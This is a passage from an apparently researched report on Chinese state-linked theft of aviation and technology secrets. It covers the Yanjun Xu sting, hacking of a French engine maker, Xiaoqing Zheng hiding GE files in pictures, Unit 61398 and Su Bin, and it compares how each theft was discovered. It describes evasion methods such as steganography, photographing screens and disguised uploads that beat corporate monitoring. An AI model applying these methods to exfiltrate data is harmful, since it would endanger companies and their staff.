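Xu relied on Chinese experts linked to state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to judge the technology. Before a visit, they met him to learn which technology he wanted. They met the visitor during the trip, then assessed what Xu had obtained and suggested follow-up requests.

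The talks also gave the MSS access to the visitors' computers. MSS officers took their guests to dinner while others hacked or copied the computers left in the hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*. A visitor who talked only about published research could still lose confidential files without knowing it.

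### David Zheng and GE's composite fan

The fan at the front of a jet engine produces much of the thrust by pushing most of the air around the engine's core. GE Aviation made fan blades from composites, materials that combine strong fibres with resin and weigh less than metal. The Justice Department said no other company had been able to duplicate GE's composite fan.

In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing university, contacted David Zheng on LinkedIn. Zheng was a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in the composite blades. Chen offered to cover his travel costs and suggested that he talk about composite materials in engines. Zheng accepted but warned that an agreement with GE barred him from discussing his own work or sharing proprietary information.

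Zheng did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five proprietary training documents to his personal computer without permission. American law restricted their export. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui" and, after the talk, gave him $3,500, which Zheng understood had come from Xu. Nobody has publicly established whether the MSS copied the five documents.

The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on the FBI controlled his side of the correspondence.

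Xu's requests grew over the next three months. In January 2018 he asked for information on system specifications and the design process. GE, which was working with the FBI, supplied a two-page document with a label warning that it was proprietary, and Zheng emailed it to Xu. The label made it harder for Xu to claim later that he had wanted only public information.

In February Xu asked for the file directory of Zheng's work computer, a list of every file on it, and explained how to make one. Sending a list of file names is less obviously a betrayal than sending the files, and the list would let Xu and his experts choose what to request. Once Xu had it, he asked Zheng to copy the files to a portable drive before the trip and bring the computer to Europe. He called what Zheng had already provided "pretty good stuff".

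James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified that every intelligence service recruits people in steps. In his view, the request for the laptop showed that Xu thought he had an agent who was ready to provide information. The defence objected that Olson was telling jurors what Xu intended. The trial judge told jurors to disregard any testimony about Xu's intent, and the appeals court upheld the judge's handling of the testimony.

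### The arrest in Belgium

American police usually cannot arrest MSS officers because the officers work in China. Zheng told Xu that he could not visit China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe, so Xu agreed to meet him there. Zheng insisted on Belgium, and Xu suggested a coffee shop where Zheng's colleagues would not see them.

Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague, Xu Heng, on 1 April 2018 at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and envelopes containing $7,000. He also had photographs of Zheng's family and a handwritten page of detailed questions about the fan blades, with a diagram.

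Investigators recovered messages and documents about Xu's intelligence work from the two men's phones. Someone remotely erased one of their four phones soon after the arrest, before agents could read it.

### Convictions for attempt and conspiracy

Belgium extradited Xu, the first Chinese intelligence officer to face trial in the United States after extradition, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. On 5 November 2021 a Cincinnati jury found him guilty of all four counts:

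- conspiracy to commit economic espionage
- conspiracy to steal trade secrets
- attempted economic espionage
- attempted theft of trade secrets

The attempt counts concerned GE's fan blades, while the conspiracy counts covered aviation companies more broadly from 2013 to 2018. None of the counts required prosecutors to prove that Xu had obtained a trade secret. Xu argued that he sought only openly available information. Davis replied that, in that case, Xu would not have needed to use an alias, have a cover story in Europe or warn Zheng not to use his GE email for sensitive material.

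The conspiracy verdicts do not establish what Xu did to each company. Jurors had to agree that he had joined one overall plan and that a member had taken at least one step to advance it, but they did not have to agree on which step. Some could have relied on the talks and others on the hacking of Safran, as Xu's lawyers complained on appeal.

Judge Timothy Black sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. To estimate the harm Xu had intended, Black assumed that a Chinese competitor would take no more than 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which came to $50,094,000 in profit. Probation officers had suggested between $65 million and $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine, while Xu argued for zero. Black's figure is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that GE lost anything.

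Xu argued on appeal that other trade secret thieves had received much shorter sentences. Davis answered that those thieves were employees who had stolen from their own companies, not international spies who had targeted foreign companies for five years. The appeals court upheld the convictions and sentence in August 2024.

Xu served about a third of his 20-year sentence. Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich (2024), in *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*, reported that President Joe Biden granted clemency to Xu and two other Chinese nationals on 22 November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange. Despite the headline, only two of the three were spies; the third case concerned child pornography. China released three Americans. Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024), in *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people*, counted four people returned to China, but other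 reports described a three-for-three exchange. The broadcaster VOA reported that American prison records then listed Xu as "not in federal custody".

### Ji Chaoqun and the search for recruits

Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, helped Xu, in Nanjing, learn which engineers abroad might accept an invitation. Xu registered Ji as an overseas MSS agent in January 2014. He gave Ji the names of at least nine people in the United States as possible recruits, and Ji obtained background reports on them. The U.S. Department of Justice did not identify anyone the MSS recruited as a result.

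Ji joined the US Army in May 2016 through a programme for foreigners with scarce skills, such as fluent Chinese. He hoped to become a citizen quickly and get a top-secret clearance. He later told an undercover FBI agent that his military ID let him into any base, and offered to photograph aircraft carriers for the MSS.

A Chicago jury convicted Ji in September 2022 of working for the MSS under Xu's direction. The case documents an early stage of recruiting people with access to trade secrets, but a count of trade-secret prosecutions could easily miss it because it did not concern stolen secrets. The 2024 exchange also freed Ji.

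### Hackers and insiders at a French engine maker

The U.S. Department of Justice's October 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui*, charged ten people. Two were officers of the ministry's Jiangsu branch, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, and five were hackers whom prosecutors said the officers directed. Another two, Tian Xi and Gu Gen, worked for a French aerospace manufacturer in Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu, and the tenth was a friend of one of the hackers.

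Prosecutors alleged that the group hacked 13 companies, most of them in aerospace, between January 2010 and May 2015. The main target was a turbofan, the type of jet engine used on airliners, which the French company was developing with an American partner. The hackers also broke into companies that made parts for the engine. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time.

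The indictment names neither the French company nor the officer who handled its two employees, but the officer was almost certainly Xu. Davis referred to the hacking of Safran, and prosecutors presented evidence at Xu's trial that he had directed the planting of malware at a French engine maker.

He met Tian, a product manager, at a Suzhou restaurant in November 2013. Later that month he wrote that he would bring the "horse", meaning a Trojan horse (a malicious program disguised as something harmless). "Can you take the Frenchmen out to dinner tonight?" he asked, explaining that he would pretend to run into them there. In December he asked Tian three times whether he had planted the program.

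Other members of the group tried to get in by email. On 17 January 2014 the officer met Gu, who managed the Suzhou office's computer systems and their security. Gu told him that the company was warning staff about a fake email made to look as if it came from senior management. The officer asked Chai whether his group had sent it, and Chai replied that they had sent one under the name of network management. Eight days later Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted, "The horse was planted this morning."

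The malware then made the infected laptop contact an internet address the group controlled. After a company computer contacted another such address on 19 February, American authorities alerted the French. The company asked Gu to inspect the record, and on 26 February the officer told Chai about the request. A few hours later, someone deleted the address from an account that one of the hackers controlled.

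The company learned of the malware about a month after Tian had allegedly installed it. Google took much longer to discover Linwei Ding's uploads. But the company learned of it through a foreign government, and it gave part of the investigation to an employee who prosecutors say was helping the intruders. The operation also continued after the company found one infected computer. In September 2014, according to the indictment, the hackers used one of the French company's web domains to infect a parts supplier in Oregon, which did not find and remove the malware until the following May.

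The allegations show how closely recruitment and hacking could be linked. An employee with a USB drive did not have to persuade colleagues to open an email that might put them on guard. Prosecutors also accused two officers, Zha and Chai, of supervising the intrusions, and Davis wrote that both had helped Xu recruit visiting experts.

Hackers can also use the tools of an official operation for other purposes. Prosecutors alleged that one hacker, Zhang Zhang-Gui, gave some of the group's malware to his friend Li Xiao, and that the two used it for their own criminal ends. Finding malware that the MSS has used is therefore weaker evidence of an official order than finding messages between an officer and a hacker.

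The charges are for hacking rather than economic espionage, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the material included trade secrets or that anyone meant to benefit China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* calls the charges "merely accusations", and no court appears to have tested them since. Xu's trial covered some of the same events, but his convictions do not establish what Tian, Gu or the hackers did.

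### Xiaoqing Zheng at GE Power

Another GE engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, developed seals for steam turbines at GE Power in Schenectady, New York. The seals limit leakage between moving and stationary parts, and similar technology can be used in aircraft engines. *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), an appeals court opinion, sets out the evidence from Zheng's trial.

In January 2016, Zheng told GE that he and his brothers had registered a company in China to supply parts for civil aircraft engines. GE replied ten months later that it saw no immediate conflict of interest, but told him to be extremely careful not to use its proprietary information. By then he had set up another Chinese company with his nephew, Zhaoxi Zhang. Both companies planned to develop turbine seals.

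Zheng encrypted GE files and hid some of them inside ordinary-looking pictures, a technique called steganography. He emailed the pictures from his GE account to his personal account. On two other occasions, he sent GE files from his personal account to Zhang.

| Date | How Zheng sent the files | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2017 | To himself, inside a picture of bamboo shoots | Three files with drawings of gas turbine blades |
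| 22 August 2017 | To Zhang, as an attachment | Three files, including a drawing of a steam turbine seal |
| 1 September 2017 | To Zhang, as an attachment | Seven files on testing seals and on a type of seal |
| 23 October 2017 | To himself, inside two pictures of machinery | Designs for parts of gas turbine combustion chambers |
| 5 July 2018 | To himself, inside a picture of a sunrise | 40 files on the design and testing of carbon seals |

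After the September email, he told Zhang to delete everything after downloading it. The sunrise email had the subject line "nice view".

GE began to look at Xiaoqing Zheng because of a tip from the FBI. In November 2017, the FBI's Cincinnati office learned that he had given a talk that summer at the Nanjing university where David Zheng had spoken. Nardini described the Cincinnati investigation as unrelated to Xiaoqing Zheng. It was probably the Xu investigation, given the city, the month and the university. After the FBI told GE Power about the talk, the company's head of cyber security found more than 400 encrypted and renamed files on Xiaoqing Zheng's work computer. He had never seen a GE employee encrypt files on a work computer before.

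In June 2018 GE secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he used the encryption program. About three weeks later, the software recorded him preparing the sunrise picture. This gave investigators unusually direct evidence, but GE did not stop the email, and Zheng flew to China the next day. The FBI searched his home and arrested him on 1 August, the day after he returned.

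GE found the encrypted files between five months and a year after the first known transfer. Encryption hid their contents but also made them stand out. Like Google, GE could see what had happened once it knew whose computer to examine.

### The split verdict

In March 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him of two counts of economic espionage and two of theft, and could not agree on the other seven counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, below the recommended range of 63 to 78 months.

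Jurors could consistently have been sure of the plan but unsure about individual files, since a conspiracy does not require a real trade secret. Although the jury never convicted Zheng of stealing a trade secret, Nardini described the files as misappropriated trade secrets because an appeals court assessing a conviction views the evidence in the light most favourable to prosecutors.

On appeal, Zheng argued that economic espionage requires a government sponsor, as Ding's lawyers later did. The court rejected the argument in August 2024, and Nardini wrote that under the law "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a government recruits. Nothing in the opinion shows that the MSS recruited Zheng.

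The evidence did show official support for Zheng's businesses. In 2016 Zhang told him that a provincial committee had approved their application for a 50-million direct investment fund and a governor planned to visit. Zheng also belonged to the Thousand Talents Program, which the Communist Party oversees and which offers money and other incentives to researchers who bring knowledge to China. His companies pursued agreements with two public universities and a state-owned engine research institute.

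The timing helps explain why Zheng's espionage conviction survived while Ding's did not. Zheng was seeking state money at least nine months before he sent himself the bamboo picture, whereas the evidence of Ding's interest in state customers dates from months after the charged uploads. Nardini also held that a person who wants to enrich himself can also intend to benefit a government.

Nardini's opinion held that jurors could have treated Zheng's own companies as instruments of the Chinese state, partly because local officials had supported them. By that reasoning, an engineer who steals files for a subsidised Chinese start-up might commit economic espionage without meeting an intelligence officer.

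### The evidence that the state directed the thefts

Xu's case is the strongest evidence of state direction among the prosecutions for stealing or seeking technology for Chinese recipients. In the Apple, Google and Micron cases, observers have to infer any government role from public policies, subsidies or the ownership of the recipient. Xu was a government officer whose job was to obtain foreign technology. His phones held messages about that work, experts tied to state companies assessed what he obtained, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. Ji's conviction in another court supports the same account of how Xu operated.

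The prisoner exchange adds little to the evidence. Beijing had an obvious reason to want an intelligence officer back, but the deal also included a man who was not a spy.

The case does not show how high in the government the decisions were made. The trial evidence connected Xu, an officer in a provincial branch of the ministry, to local colleagues and aviation experts, but not to an order from the national leadership about GE. Civil aviation was a declared national priority, so a provincial officer could have chosen GE on his own initiative. The state would still have directed the attempted theft, but the case would be weaker evidence for the kind of centrally coordinated campaign that some warnings about AI describe.

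The lack of similar evidence in other cases is hard to interpret. Prosecutors could prove Xu's role largely because he travelled to Europe carrying his phones. If Zheng had agreed to meet in Nanjing, American investigators might have had little more than an alias, some online messages and $3,500. An engineer may also not know that the university official who invites him works with an intelligence officer. Intelligence officers could therefore have been behind some cases that look purely commercial, but one officer's arrest is not enough to estimate how many.

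Xu's branch used both insiders and hackers, so the case does not support treating them as separate threats. A company that guarded only against strangers on its network would have missed much of what he did. American prosecutors have also charged hackers from Chinese military units and contractors, which often worked without help from insiders.

### China's airliner engines in 2026

The C919, China's rival to the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX, still uses an imported engine, the LEAP-1C. The engine comes from CFM, a joint venture between GE and Safran, two of the companies Xu targeted. The state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China is developing the CJ-1000A to replace the LEAP-1C.

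The engine's developers aimed to have it in service by 2020, but analysts now expect 2028 to 2030 at the earliest, according to *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet*, a December 2026 article on the German site airliners.de. The engine has completed most of its certification tests, and Chinese regulators may approve it in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于 2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha. It must then pass test flights on the C919. The developers aim for it to burn 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C.

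Stolen drawings would not remove most of that work. Regulators test a new engine in extreme conditions, such as ice, large amounts of water and bird strikes. Fitting it to an already approved airliner counts as a major design change, so engineers must recheck the structural loads, the airflow over the wings and the engine's compatibility with the flight controls.

The delay has made China vulnerable. The United States suspended exports of the LEAP-1C for a time in 2025 during a trade dispute. Deliveries by COMAC, the state-owned company that makes the C919, fell 35 per cent in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and other equipment, according to CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*

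None of this shows whether stolen data helped the CJ-1000A. Xu's attempt to get the fan designs failed, and no court has established what the hackers took from the makers of the turbofan or whether Chinese engineers used it. The engine might be even later without such data. But if the hackers did take the designs prosecutors described, China has had access to them for more than a decade and still has no airliner engine of its own in commercial service.

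## Chinese state hackers charged in the United States

Hackers in China can take a company's files without an employee's help. The MSS officers accused of hacking a French engine maker allegedly used insiders as well, but prosecutors described no insider help in their cases against five army officers, the businessman Su Bin and the contractor Xu Zewei. Of these seven men, only Su has been convicted.

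### The charges against Unit 61398

In May 2014 American prosecutors announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). These were the first American criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Prosecutors accused three of the officers, Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang and Wen Xinyu, of breaking into American organisations or trying to. The other two, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui, allegedly managed the internet domains that the hackers used.

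The alleged victims were five companies and a trade union, and all six had business or a dispute with China at the time.

| Victim | Dealings with China | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, nuclear plants | Building four plants there and negotiating technology transfers with a state-owned company | Designs for pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings; executives' emails (2010–11) |
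| SolarWorld, solar panels | Trade dispute over cheap Chinese imports | Thousands of files on finances, costs and production, and lawyers' advice (2012) |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers (2010) |
| Allegheny Technologies, metals | Joint venture and trade dispute with a state-owned company | Login details for almost every employee (2012) |
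| United Steelworkers, a union | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy (2012) |
| Alcoa, aluminium | New partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the partnership (2008) |

At U.S. Steel and Alcoa, the hackers began with spearphishing, or emails designed to trick particular people into letting an intruder in. Sun allegedly emailed U.S. Steel employees shortly before a preliminary ruling in a trade case, and some of the emails installed malicious software. Three days later, Wang took a list of the company's computers and began looking for vulnerable ones.

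The Westinghouse designs and perhaps SolarWorld's production data resemble the engineering secrets in the other cases. Most of the other material would have been more useful to a negotiator or a lawyer than to an engineer. The charges are therefore stronger evidence that the Chinese military spied for state-owned companies than that those companies learned to make anything new.

The indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) also alleged that Chinese firms hired Unit 61398 for information technology services. According to the indictment, one of them, the state-owned company in dispute with Allegheny, had the unit build a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Companies that can hire military hackers may be able to choose targets themselves, without a ministry's involvement.

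None of the five officers appears to have been arrested by December 2026. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and federal courts generally cannot begin a trial without the defendant. Officials admitted at the time that they had little prospect of bringing the men to justice, according to The National Memo's *U.S. Indicts 5 Chinese Officers, Alleging Economic Espionage*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) described the charges as part of a wider American effort to establish an international norm against commercial hacking. China denied that its army engaged in economic espionage. Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014) reported that China also summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

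### Su Bin and Boeing's C-17 files

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen with a home in Canada, ran a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with two hackers in China to break into American companies' computers and export military data illegally. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how the three men divided the work.

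Su knew the aviation industry, so he chose the targets. In December 2009 he emailed one of the hackers the names and positions of American executives under the subject line "Target". By January 2010 the hackers were inside the network of Boeing, which made the C-17 military transport aircraft. On 21 January one of them sent Su listings of C-17 files and asked which were important. Four days later Su returned a list with the useful files marked in yellow.

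That list ran to 1,467 pages, and Su highlighted 146 files and folders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). His choices saved the hacker from downloading and examining unneeded material. Su also translated stolen documents and showed some of the C-17 files to experts in China. The MSS officer Yanjun Xu later asked the GE engineer David Zheng for the same kind of file list.

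The C-17 files were hard to reach. In messages quoted by Defense News (2016), the group described a Boeing network of about 10,000 machines and said the files were on a separate secret network. That network was normally physically isolated and could be connected only after project staff verified their codes. The group said it found the files through "painstaking labor and slow groping".

Boeing took three years to discover the intrusion, according to an extract from Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War* published by OODA Loop. That is almost twice as long as Google took to discover Linwei Ding's uploads. The whole conspiracy lasted from October 2008 to May 2014, according to the plea agreement, although the Justice Department gave March 2014 as the end date when it announced the sentence.

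Nobody has publicly established how much the hackers took. Sciutto wrote that they claimed to have about 630,000 C-17 files, totalling 65 gigabytes, while prosecutors cited a claim of 85,000. Kidwell, a historian for the US Air Force's investigators, gave the larger figure as fact in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. The hackers may have exaggerated to impress the people who received their reports, but the theft is not in doubt. The Register (2014) reported that an FBI agent had found that a file listing in the group's emails matched Boeing's systems in extensive detail. Su later admitted his part.

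The hackers were Chinese military officers, and the group addressed reports to the PLA's intelligence department, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. But Su, a private businessman, told the officers whom to target and which files to steal. He admitted that he had hoped to sell the data, and according to the FBI's complaint, he called one Chinese company "too stingy". The officers may have been doing their jobs, making money on the side, or both.

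Kidwell wrote that the files allowed China to reverse engineer many aircraft parts. That is plausible, since the files included design plans and maintenance manuals, but she named none of the parts. Defense News noted the resemblance between the C-17 and China's Y-20 transport. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, only three years after the hackers got into Boeing, so its basic design was probably settled before the hackers could have contributed much.

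Su could be prosecuted because he spent time outside China. Canadian police arrested him in the summer of 2014, and he agreed in February 2016 to be sent to the United States. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison and his lawyers for 30. In July 2016 Judge Christina Snyder sentenced him to 46 months and fined him $10,000.

Su's original indictment concerned trade secrets, but he pleaded guilty to a single count that covered hacking and arms exports. Prosecutors argued at sentencing that at least two of the stolen files, about the F-35 and F-22 fighter jets, were trade secrets. A tally of convictions under the Economic Espionage Act would still leave him out.

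### The 2015 pledge and the fall in reported intrusions

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for companies' commercial advantage. The pledge would have ruled out most of what prosecutors accused Unit 61398 of. It did not cover spying for military or political purposes, so China could have argued that stealing the plans of a military aircraft was still allowed.

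In June 2016 the security company FireEye said that successful break-ins it saw by China-based groups had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the public exposure of Chinese hacking were among the causes. The 2014 charges may also have helped, even without a trial.

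Researchers and officials disagreed about whether the thefts had become rarer. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and reported that the remaining hackers had become more focused. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had seen hackers linked to the Chinese government try to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the pledge. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, accused China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed.

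Later charges gave some support to both sides. In 2017 prosecutors accused three men connected to a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, of stealing satellite navigation technology from the American company Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016, after the pledge. But prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered the theft, so the case does not show that Beijing broke its promise. In 2018 they accused two men of working with the MSS and breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers. Those firms are less likely to notice such an intrusion because the company managing their computers is supposed to have access.

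If reported intrusions fell only because hackers became better at hiding, investigators should since have uncovered many more thefts from 2015 and 2016. They have found some, but no public count shows whether these make up for the fall. Most likely, the army's conspicuous hacking of companies declined while the MSS and its contractors carried on more quietly. Thefts therefore probably fell less than reported intrusions did.

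### Private contractors and the extradition of Xu Zewei

Many of the hackers charged since 2017 worked for private firms. In March 2025, for example, prosecutors charged eight employees of the company i-Soon, along with two police officers who had allegedly directed some of their work. Prosecutors said i-Soon billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The company also allegedly hacked some targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it found.

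China's use of contract hackers makes it harder to establish whether the state directed a particular theft, because an agency may have ordered it or may have bought stolen data that a contractor already had. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, contractors also sell material to other buyers when the government does not want it.

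Prosecutors say that Xu Zewei (not the MSS officer Yanjun Xu) worked for a Shanghai company called Powerock and took direct orders from officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau. On 19 February 2020 he allegedly told an officer that he had broken into the network of a university in Texas. Three days later the officer allegedly told him to get into the mailboxes of particular Covid-19 researchers, and he later confirmed that he had the mailboxes' contents.

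Xu is also accused of taking part in Hafnium, a much less selective campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software from late 2020. The FBI said the campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. One of his alleged victims was an international law firm, where the hackers searched mailboxes for information about American policymakers. That search looks more like political than commercial spying.

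Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He pleaded not guilty and says the police arrested the wrong man, The Hacker News (2026) reported. No trial appears to have taken place by December 2026. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large in October, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on where he was, according to *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* (Greig, 2026).

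The nine counts against Xu are for hacking, fraud and identity theft, not for stealing trade secrets, even though prosecutors say he stole research.

### The 2010 Google intrusion and the limits of court records

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its corporate systems the previous month and stolen intellectual property. It said they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies and had tried to read the emails of Chinese human rights activists. Google did not say what the hackers had taken. The New York Times later reported that the stolen material included software from the system that controlled users' passwords across most of Google's services.

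American prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone. They would have had to identify the people responsible and reveal some of the evidence, and the accused would probably have stayed in China anyway. Google spoke out, but most of the other companies said nothing, so a list based on victims' own announcements would be incomplete too.

Remote hacking needs its own reference class. Most of the insiders in the Apple, Google and GE cases lived in the United States, where the FBI could search their homes and arrest them. Whether a hacker reaches an American court depends largely on where they live or travel, as with Su, who had a home in Canada, and Xu Zewei, who took a holiday in Italy. So the number of convicted hackers is a very poor guide to how often hackers steal.

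Anyone relying on convictions alone would wrongly conclude that only insiders threatened Google. Court records include Ding, who copied documents he was allowed to read, but not the hackers who broke into the company's systems more than twelve years before his first upload.

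## Methods, detection and results compared across the cases

Thirteen of the thefts and attempted thefts described so far are documented well enough to compare. In the table, the lag is the time between the first known taking and the owner's discovery, and the state column shows whether a court has found that the Chinese state took part. Where nobody has been convicted, the entries are based on charges.

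| Who took it, and how | Taken → discovered (lag) | What led to discovery | Recipient or intended recipient | State role proven? | Legal outcome | Known benefit to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple: downloads, hardware | April → May 2018 (days for the files) | His resignation meeting | Himself or Xpeng | No, not alleged | Guilty plea | None |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple: photographs, backup drive | Date unclear → January 2019 (at most about 6 months) | Colleague saw his camera | A Chinese car company he had applied to | No, not alleged | Charge pending | None |
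| Weibao Wang, Apple: files on his own devices | August 2016 or April 2018 → May 2018 (21 months or 1) | Log review after he left | "Company One" | No, not alleged | Charged; in China | None |
| Linwei Ding, Google: notes saved as PDFs, then uploaded | May 2022 → December 2023 (19 months) | Outside tip about his sales pitch | His start-up, Zhisuan | No | Convicted of theft; acquitted of espionage | Investment, but no known product |
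| J. T. Ho and Kenny Wang, Micron: drives, online account | October 2015 → by February 2017 (about 16 months or less) | Not public | UMC, for Fujian Jinhua | No | Both men convicted; UMC pleaded guilty; Jinhua acquitted | Saved UMC time and cost |
| Former Samsung staff: handwritten notes | 2016 → not public | Not public | CXMT | No | Some individuals convicted; CXMT not charged | Allegedly a working memory process |
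| Walter Liew and DuPont retirees: papers, advice | 1991–2005 → 2009 (4 to 18 years) | First clue not public; later an anonymous letter | Pangang, state-owned | Encouragement shown, direction of the theft not proven | Liew convicted; Pangang case dismissed | No known output |
| David Zheng, GE Aviation: documents taken to China | 2017 → November 2017 (under 8 months) | FBI investigation | MSS officer Yanjun Xu | Yes | Xu convicted of attempt and conspiracy | None |
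| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE Power: files hidden in pictures | June 2017 → by June 2018 (5 to 12 months) | FBI tip | His own companies in China | Local support shown, direction not proven | Convicted of conspiracy only | None |
| Hackers and two employees, French engine maker: malware | January → February 2014 (1 month) | Warning from American authorities | MSS officers | Alleged | Charged; no known trial | Unknown |
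| Su Bin and two hackers, Boeing | January 2010 → about 2013 (3 years) | Not public | Chinese army and possible buyers | Not tested at trial | Su pleaded guilty | Disputed |
| Unit 61398, six victims: hacking | 2008–12 → not public | Not public | State-owned companies | Alleged | Charged; no arrests | Unknown |
| Xu Zewei, Texas university: hacking | February 2020 → not public | Not public | MSS officers | Alleged | Pleaded not guilty | Unknown |

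### How long discovery took

Ten of the thirteen rows have enough dates to calculate the lag between theft and detection. In five of those ten, the owner noticed within a year. Google, Boeing and DuPont took longer, and the dates for Micron and Weibao Wang's files are too uncertain to tell. Apple found Zhang's downloads within days, but by his own account he had removed the circuit boards and the server at least a month earlier.

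Short lags are also easier to observe, because a theft enters the record only when somebody discovers it. If files were stolen in January 2025 and the company found out by December 2026, the lag is at most 23 months. If discovery takes as long as it did at Boeing, the same theft will not enter the record until 2028. The recent thefts already on record will therefore make discovery look faster than it really is.

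### What gave the thieves away

Zhang aroused suspicion by the way he resigned, and Chen by taking photographs in front of a colleague. The Wire China reported that someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about Ding's pitch in Beijing. An anonymous letter-writer accused Liew, although DuPont already had its own suspicions. In the three engine and turbine cases, American authorities knew before the companies did. Those three cases all seem to lead back to one provincial branch of the MSS, so they should not count as independent evidence of how often the authorities spot thefts.

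For seven of the thefts, it is reasonably clear what led to their discovery, and technical monitoring alone exposed none of them. Wang's theft could be an exception, since prosecutors have not explained why Apple reviewed his logs, but the investigation of Zhang is the more likely reason for the review.

Google's monitoring came closest to detecting the theft. In December 2023 it flagged 66 files that Ding had uploaded. Some contained information about Google employees, so the company's security staff worried that he might be planning to poach colleagues. The investigator closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

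Google's security staff explained at trial why they had missed the earlier uploads. One system recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity every day, and another, which tracked uploads and downloads, recorded six million events a day. Ding's copying and pasting also removed the authors' names and folder locations that a third program relied on to recognise sensitive material. The volume alone is a serious obstacle, because a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those six million events would raise 600 false alarms a day.

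Google did not flag that an intern had scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding's laptop was in China. Volume is a weaker excuse for missing this than for missing the disguised uploads. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific", which seems fair about the badge scans but harsh about the uploads.

Some thieves avoided network monitoring. Chen used a camera, a Samsung researcher allegedly wrote out manufacturing steps by hand, and DuPont's retirees had paper documents. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a survey of Chinese economic espionage by the think tank ITIF, says that Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get around the company's security measures. A jury convicted her in 2021 of stealing formulas for food-can coatings.

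Monitoring alone exposed none of the seven thefts, but this is weak evidence that monitoring fails. Even if it exposed 35 per cent of all thefts, a random sample of seven would contain no such case about one time in twenty. These seven are also not a random sample, and they probably make monitoring look less effective than it is, because when an alarm stops a transfer, the company can dismiss the employee without calling the FBI, and no court case follows.

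Monitoring was much more useful once somebody had a suspect, as at Apple, Google and GE Power. A company that keeps good logs but suspects nobody may have recorded a theft in detail without noticing it.

### Is copying before departure typical?

Zhang and, according to prosecutors, Wang copied most of their material in their last days at Apple. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which gathers information on insider crimes from American court records and news reports, has found the same pattern in many other cases. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reported that more than half of 48 insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

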